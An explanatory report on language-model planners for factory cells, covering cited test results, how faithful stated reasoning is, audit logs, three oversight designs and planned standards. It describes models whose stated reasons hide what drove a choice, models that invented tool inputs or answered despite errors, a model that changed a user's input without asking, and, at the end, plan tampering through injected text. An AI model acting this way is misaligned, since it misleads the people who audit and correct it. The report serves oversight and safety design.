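Developers train a language model to continue text. To use one as a planner, engineers give it the goal, the state of the plant and descriptions of the functions it can use, called tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

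The tool descriptions can include preconditions, as an explicit model does, but no search procedure applies them. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) gave a language model access to laboratory equipment through descriptions in ordinary language. A limit on one tool, such as the largest drill diameter, can also be written into that tool's code, which then rejects invalid values, but a rule about the order of different tools exists only as text for the model to interpret. An engineer can read the rule "inspect only after washing" but cannot tell from it whether the model will always follow it.

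### Results from factories, laboratories and simulations

Evidence for learned planners comes mostly from simulations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) simulated a coating process with machine breakdowns and set-up times that depended on job order. The learned policies matched or beat simple dispatching rules, but the study did not investigate how they would work with human experts.

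One policy has run in a commercial factory that makes parts for elevator doors. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports that the policy finished a pilot order faster than the existing rule-based system. The order had only five workpieces. The policy assigned them to production lines and coordinated the robot, but each workpiece went through the same three operations in a fixed sequence, so the pilot is weak evidence for letting a policy choose the steps. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) reports that industrial adoption is still limited, and lists explainability, safety and operator interaction among the conditions for deployment.

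In the 2025 laboratory test by Vieira da Silva and colleagues, their language model completed all four tasks involving drilling and transport. When a user requested an unsupported drill diameter, the model prompted the user for another. When a tool rejected the material "stainless steel", the model tried "stainless" without checking with the user. This substitution was correct, but a wrong one could have set the wrong spindle speed. Four successes are also weak evidence of reliability, since a planner that fails 20% of the time has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of completing four tasks in a row.

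*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in a simulated factory that assembles wooden blocks on plates. The test compared a central coordinator, a group of agents that message one another, and a single agent that controls everything. Each design attempted each of the nine challenges ten times.

| Challenge | Coordinator | Group | Single agent |
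|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary orders, including a refill and a repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One module contains only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A conveyor reports success but does not move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |

A fixed program might not have handled the last three faults, because nobody had programmed a response to them. But when one module had only defective blocks, the coordinator usually failed, sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, after about 17 minutes on average. The only human task was to confirm a refill. The test used a fairly small open model that ran on one graphics card, so stronger models may do better.

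Language models can now plan, contrary to an older objection. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave 360 new planning problems to language models and conventional planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner 234. When they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. Newer models have come out since.

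These scores count any valid plan, not just the fastest. When a sound conventional planner finds no plan, it returns nothing, while a language model can return an invalid plan that looks complete. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every plan with the validator VAL. *A Two-Stage Reflection and Reprompting Framework* (2026) describes the same risk in manufacturing, where a language model's plan may include impossible steps or produce the wrong result.

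### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model can fluently answer the question "why milling?" It can also write out its reasoning before it chooses, which researchers call a chain of thought. It generates both explanations the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation behind the choice. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it describes that computation.

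*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out two conditions for faithfulness. Each step must matter, so replacing a statement with its opposite should change the answer. The conclusion must also depend on the reasoning as a whole. In the cell, a tester could change "the drill is broken" to "the drill works" in the planner's reasoning and let it continue. If the planner still chooses milling, the sentence about the drill did not affect its choice.

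In another test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. Suppose an old shift note recommending the milling machine changes the cell planner's choice in 40 of 100 trials. If the planner's stated reasoning mentions the note in only 8 of those 40, it discloses the note's influence 20% of the time. The other 32 explanations might give a different reason, such as a queue at the drill.

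Measured rates of faithfulness vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases, and a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. In a further study, training that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. A plant that selects its planner only by plan quality could therefore get less faithful explanations.

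*Lie to Me* (2026), however, describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the study tested only one kind of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also concludes from the literature that reasoning models are more faithful but far from perfect. These results come from tests of language models in general, so a plant cannot use them to determine how often its own planner's reasons are wrong.

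Asking people whether a language model's reasons sound right does not show whether the model invented them. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* scored the correctness of models' commands and rated the plausibility of their reasons on a five-point scale, on which an invented reason can score five. In the terms of ISO/IEC TS 6254, a plausible reason may be a justification without being a rationale.

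### What to keep as an audit record

A record of what a model did is more reliable than the model's explanation of why it did it. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with software that monitors ultrasonic welding. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, asked six language models questions such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear. The models had to query the monitoring software, and the researchers used the same software to calculate the correct answers. On the hardest tasks, the models' accuracy ranged from 39% to 100%, and three of the six made no mistakes.

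A separate audit covered 72 attempts, of which 15 failed. In all 15, the monitoring software worked but the language model misused it. Some models skipped welds, and some loaded all the welds at once and then named the first on the list. Others invented inputs for a tool that takes none and answered despite the error messages. Ajenifujah and colleagues identified the causes by replaying the logged tool calls and the values they returned. An answer based on seven of eight welds can look sensible, but the missing eighth query is visible in the log.

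For the drill failure, the plant should record the model's complete input, version and settings, along with each tool call and the value it returned. It can also keep the model's stated reasons, labelled as model output and not as the cause of the decision.

An investigator can then rerun the decision with one input changed. Suppose the planner chooses milling in 95 of 100 reruns with the drill fault and in 5 of 100 without it. This is strong evidence that the fault drives the choice, whatever explanation the planner wrote. But the reruns only show how the planner tends to behave, and the original decision could have been an exception. Reruns are also impossible once the supplier withdraws that version of the model.

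### A person approves the model's plan

In the simplest design, the language model proposes a plan, and an operator accepts or rejects it before anything moves. The operator has to find errors without much help, and automation bias makes this check unreliable. The model's stated reasons may make it even less reliable if they are convincing but don't reflect how the model produced the plan.

Approval works better when the engineer has time to review the program. Köhle and colleagues suggest, as future work, that agents write production programs in advance and test them in simulation before an engineer reviews them. In the cell, an engineer could approve a program for the milling route weeks before the drill breaks. The plant would be less flexible, however, because it could respond only to failures for which it already has a program.

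### A checker rejects invalid plans

In a second design, conventional software checks the model's plan against fixed rules. Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, tested one for robots that assemble parts together. People write the safety rules in ordinary language, and a language model helps to translate them into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Two rules for the cell might be

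- ¬inspect U wash: no inspection happens until a wash has happened;
- G ¬(robot at mill ∧ worker at mill): the robot and the worker are never at the milling machine together.

The checker converts each rule into a small state machine with a "violation" state. It then goes through every state the plan could lead to, including those in which several robots act at once. If the plan can reach a violation, the checker returns the broken rule and the events that led there to the language model, which tries to repair the plan up to five times.

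| Robots / parts / rules | Rules satisfied, language model alone | Rules satisfied, with checker | States explored | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 170 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 76% | 92% | 1,378 | 1.5 seconds |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86% | 14,618 | 25 seconds |

The results stay below 100% because the language model could not always repair the plan, so the cell must refuse to run any plan that still breaks a rule after the last attempt. The other weakness is checking time, which grew about 17-fold between the last two scenarios and would reach seven minutes with another increase of that size.

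An expert also has to confirm that the formal rules mean what people intended. A check before the plan runs can account for the worker only if the plan includes manual loading, so the cell still needs the light curtain, as in the guarded architectures of ISO/IEC TR 5469.

Buyers should ask what a plan checker tests. The validator in *SPIN* (2026) tests whether a plan has the required format, uses only permitted agents and is consistent, so a plan that sends a robot towards a worker could still pass. In a simulated block factory, a filter offered the agents only operations that were physically possible at that moment, but these could include a transfer to an occupied milling machine.

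### A conventional planner solves the problem

In the third design, the language model turns a request into a formal problem, and a conventional planner solves it. The 2026 assistance system of Vieira da Silva and colleagues is a cautious version. An existing model describes the equipment, and the language model matches the user's request to a goal in it. A person must confirm the goal before planning starts, and must also approve any change to the model that would make an impossible request possible and any change after a reported failure. The workflow fixes these approval points, so the language model cannot bypass them.

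The system, which used language models that are now old, handled 21 of 23 test cases fully correctly. One exception was the repair that dropped a transport step the user wanted, and the other was a correct but incomplete answer to a question about the equipment.

All the explanation methods for explicit-model planners work here, because a search over a written model produces the plan. The language model's translation of the operator's request remains uncertain. For example, the operator might ask for a finished housing, and the language model might write the goal as "housing has holes" instead of "housing is inspected". The planner will then correctly prove that the best plan for that goal takes 7 minutes, 1 for the move and 6 for drilling, but the customer will get a dirty, uninspected housing.

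| | Person approves | Checker rejects | Conventional planner solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plant can explain | What the model proposed and who accepted it | Also which rule a rejected plan broke | Why the plan is valid, and what the alternatives cost |
| What a person can still stop | Any plan before it runs | A new rule before use; plans only if the plant adds approval | A wrong goal or a change to the model; plans only if the plant adds approval |
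| What remains unverified | Whatever the person overlooks | Hazards without a rule; the translation of the rules | The translation of the request; anything missing from the model |

In all three designs, an operator can still halt the robot with its ordinary stop functions.

The third design, with a separate check against the assessed range, is the best choice for the example cell. The usual objection is the work of building and maintaining a formal model, which is why the 2025 laboratory test tried to do without one. That objection is weak here because the cell has only five kinds of action and the risk assessors need a precise list of them anyway, though it would be serious for a large plant whose equipment changes every week.

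### The planned IEC 63718 series

IEC TC 65, the committee for industrial measurement and control, has begun IEC 63718, a series on software agents. BSI's *Agents in industrial automation*, the proposal for part 1, cites agentic AI and language-model applications as reasons for the work. Part 1 is meant to explain what agents are and help companies decide whether to use them. Its scope closely resembles that of VDI's *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2018), a German guideline that predates today's language-model planners, so it will probably contain more concepts than requirements.

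The series is at an early stage. *Agents in industrial automation* (ISS, 2026), the Serbian standards body's entry for part 1, records it as a newly approved project on 26 January 2026. *Autonomous Agents in Control* (Legat, 2026), the project leader's slides from June 2026, marks only part 1, on fundamentals, as ongoing and all the others as in preparation. The list of parts is also unsettled. In May 2026, Belliardi titled part 2 "Development", while a proposal listed by BSI makes it a Technical Specification on use cases.

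Legat includes auditability, explainability and transparency among the special requirements of industrial applications. None of the planned titles in the series mentions these requirements or human oversight, though later drafts could cover them under quality indicators or design patterns. For now, no supplier can claim that a planner conforms to the series.

TC 65 also has an ad hoc group called "AI in Industrial Automation". Its convenor, Riccardo Mariani, also works on the functional safety documents for AI. DIN's *AI in Industrial Automation* lists a German mirror committee for the group. Ad hoc groups normally study a question and report back to their committee, and Belliardi's lists of current projects include no standard from this one.

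On 12 February 2026, the IEEE approved a project to develop the *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents*, which will map equipment that follows the ISA-95 levels to agents. NIST is collecting use cases to inform standards on industrial multi-agent systems.

### The TC 65 secretary's assessment

Belliardi, the secretary of TC 65, gave the bluntest published view of the gaps in a presentation at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The opinions in it are personal, not the committee's position. The missing items it lists include terminology, tests, evaluations, and standards for human involvement, logging and rationale.

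Belliardi argues that conventional safety and security rely on reproducible incidents and quantifiable risks. A machine-learning system can give different outputs for the same inputs, so an incident may not be reproducible. Engineers may also be unable to patch one faulty component and have to retrain the whole model on new data. In the cell, retraining to fix one bad route could change the others, so the plant would have to test them all again.

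Another warning in the slides is that "auditing may not be possible". The welding study established what happened in all 15 failures, so the warning is too pessimistic if that is what auditing means. It is more convincing if auditing means establishing why a language model made a particular choice. It hardly applies to an explicit-model planner that always gives the same result for the same inputs.

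Belliardi's possible remedies include logging decisions, documenting the rationale, and voting that includes a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real plant. Documenting the rationale will help only if the future standard carefully defines what counts as a rationale. If a paragraph written by the language model counts, a supplier could comply with text that has little to do with the decision. A better requirement would be to store the inputs and show, by changing them, which ones affect the plan.

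Belliardi considers security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI both more urgent and further behind than functional safety standards. Language-model planners are some evidence for this view, because they read orders, shift notes and tool results as text, and an intruder who can alter that text may be able to change the plan without logging in to the planner.
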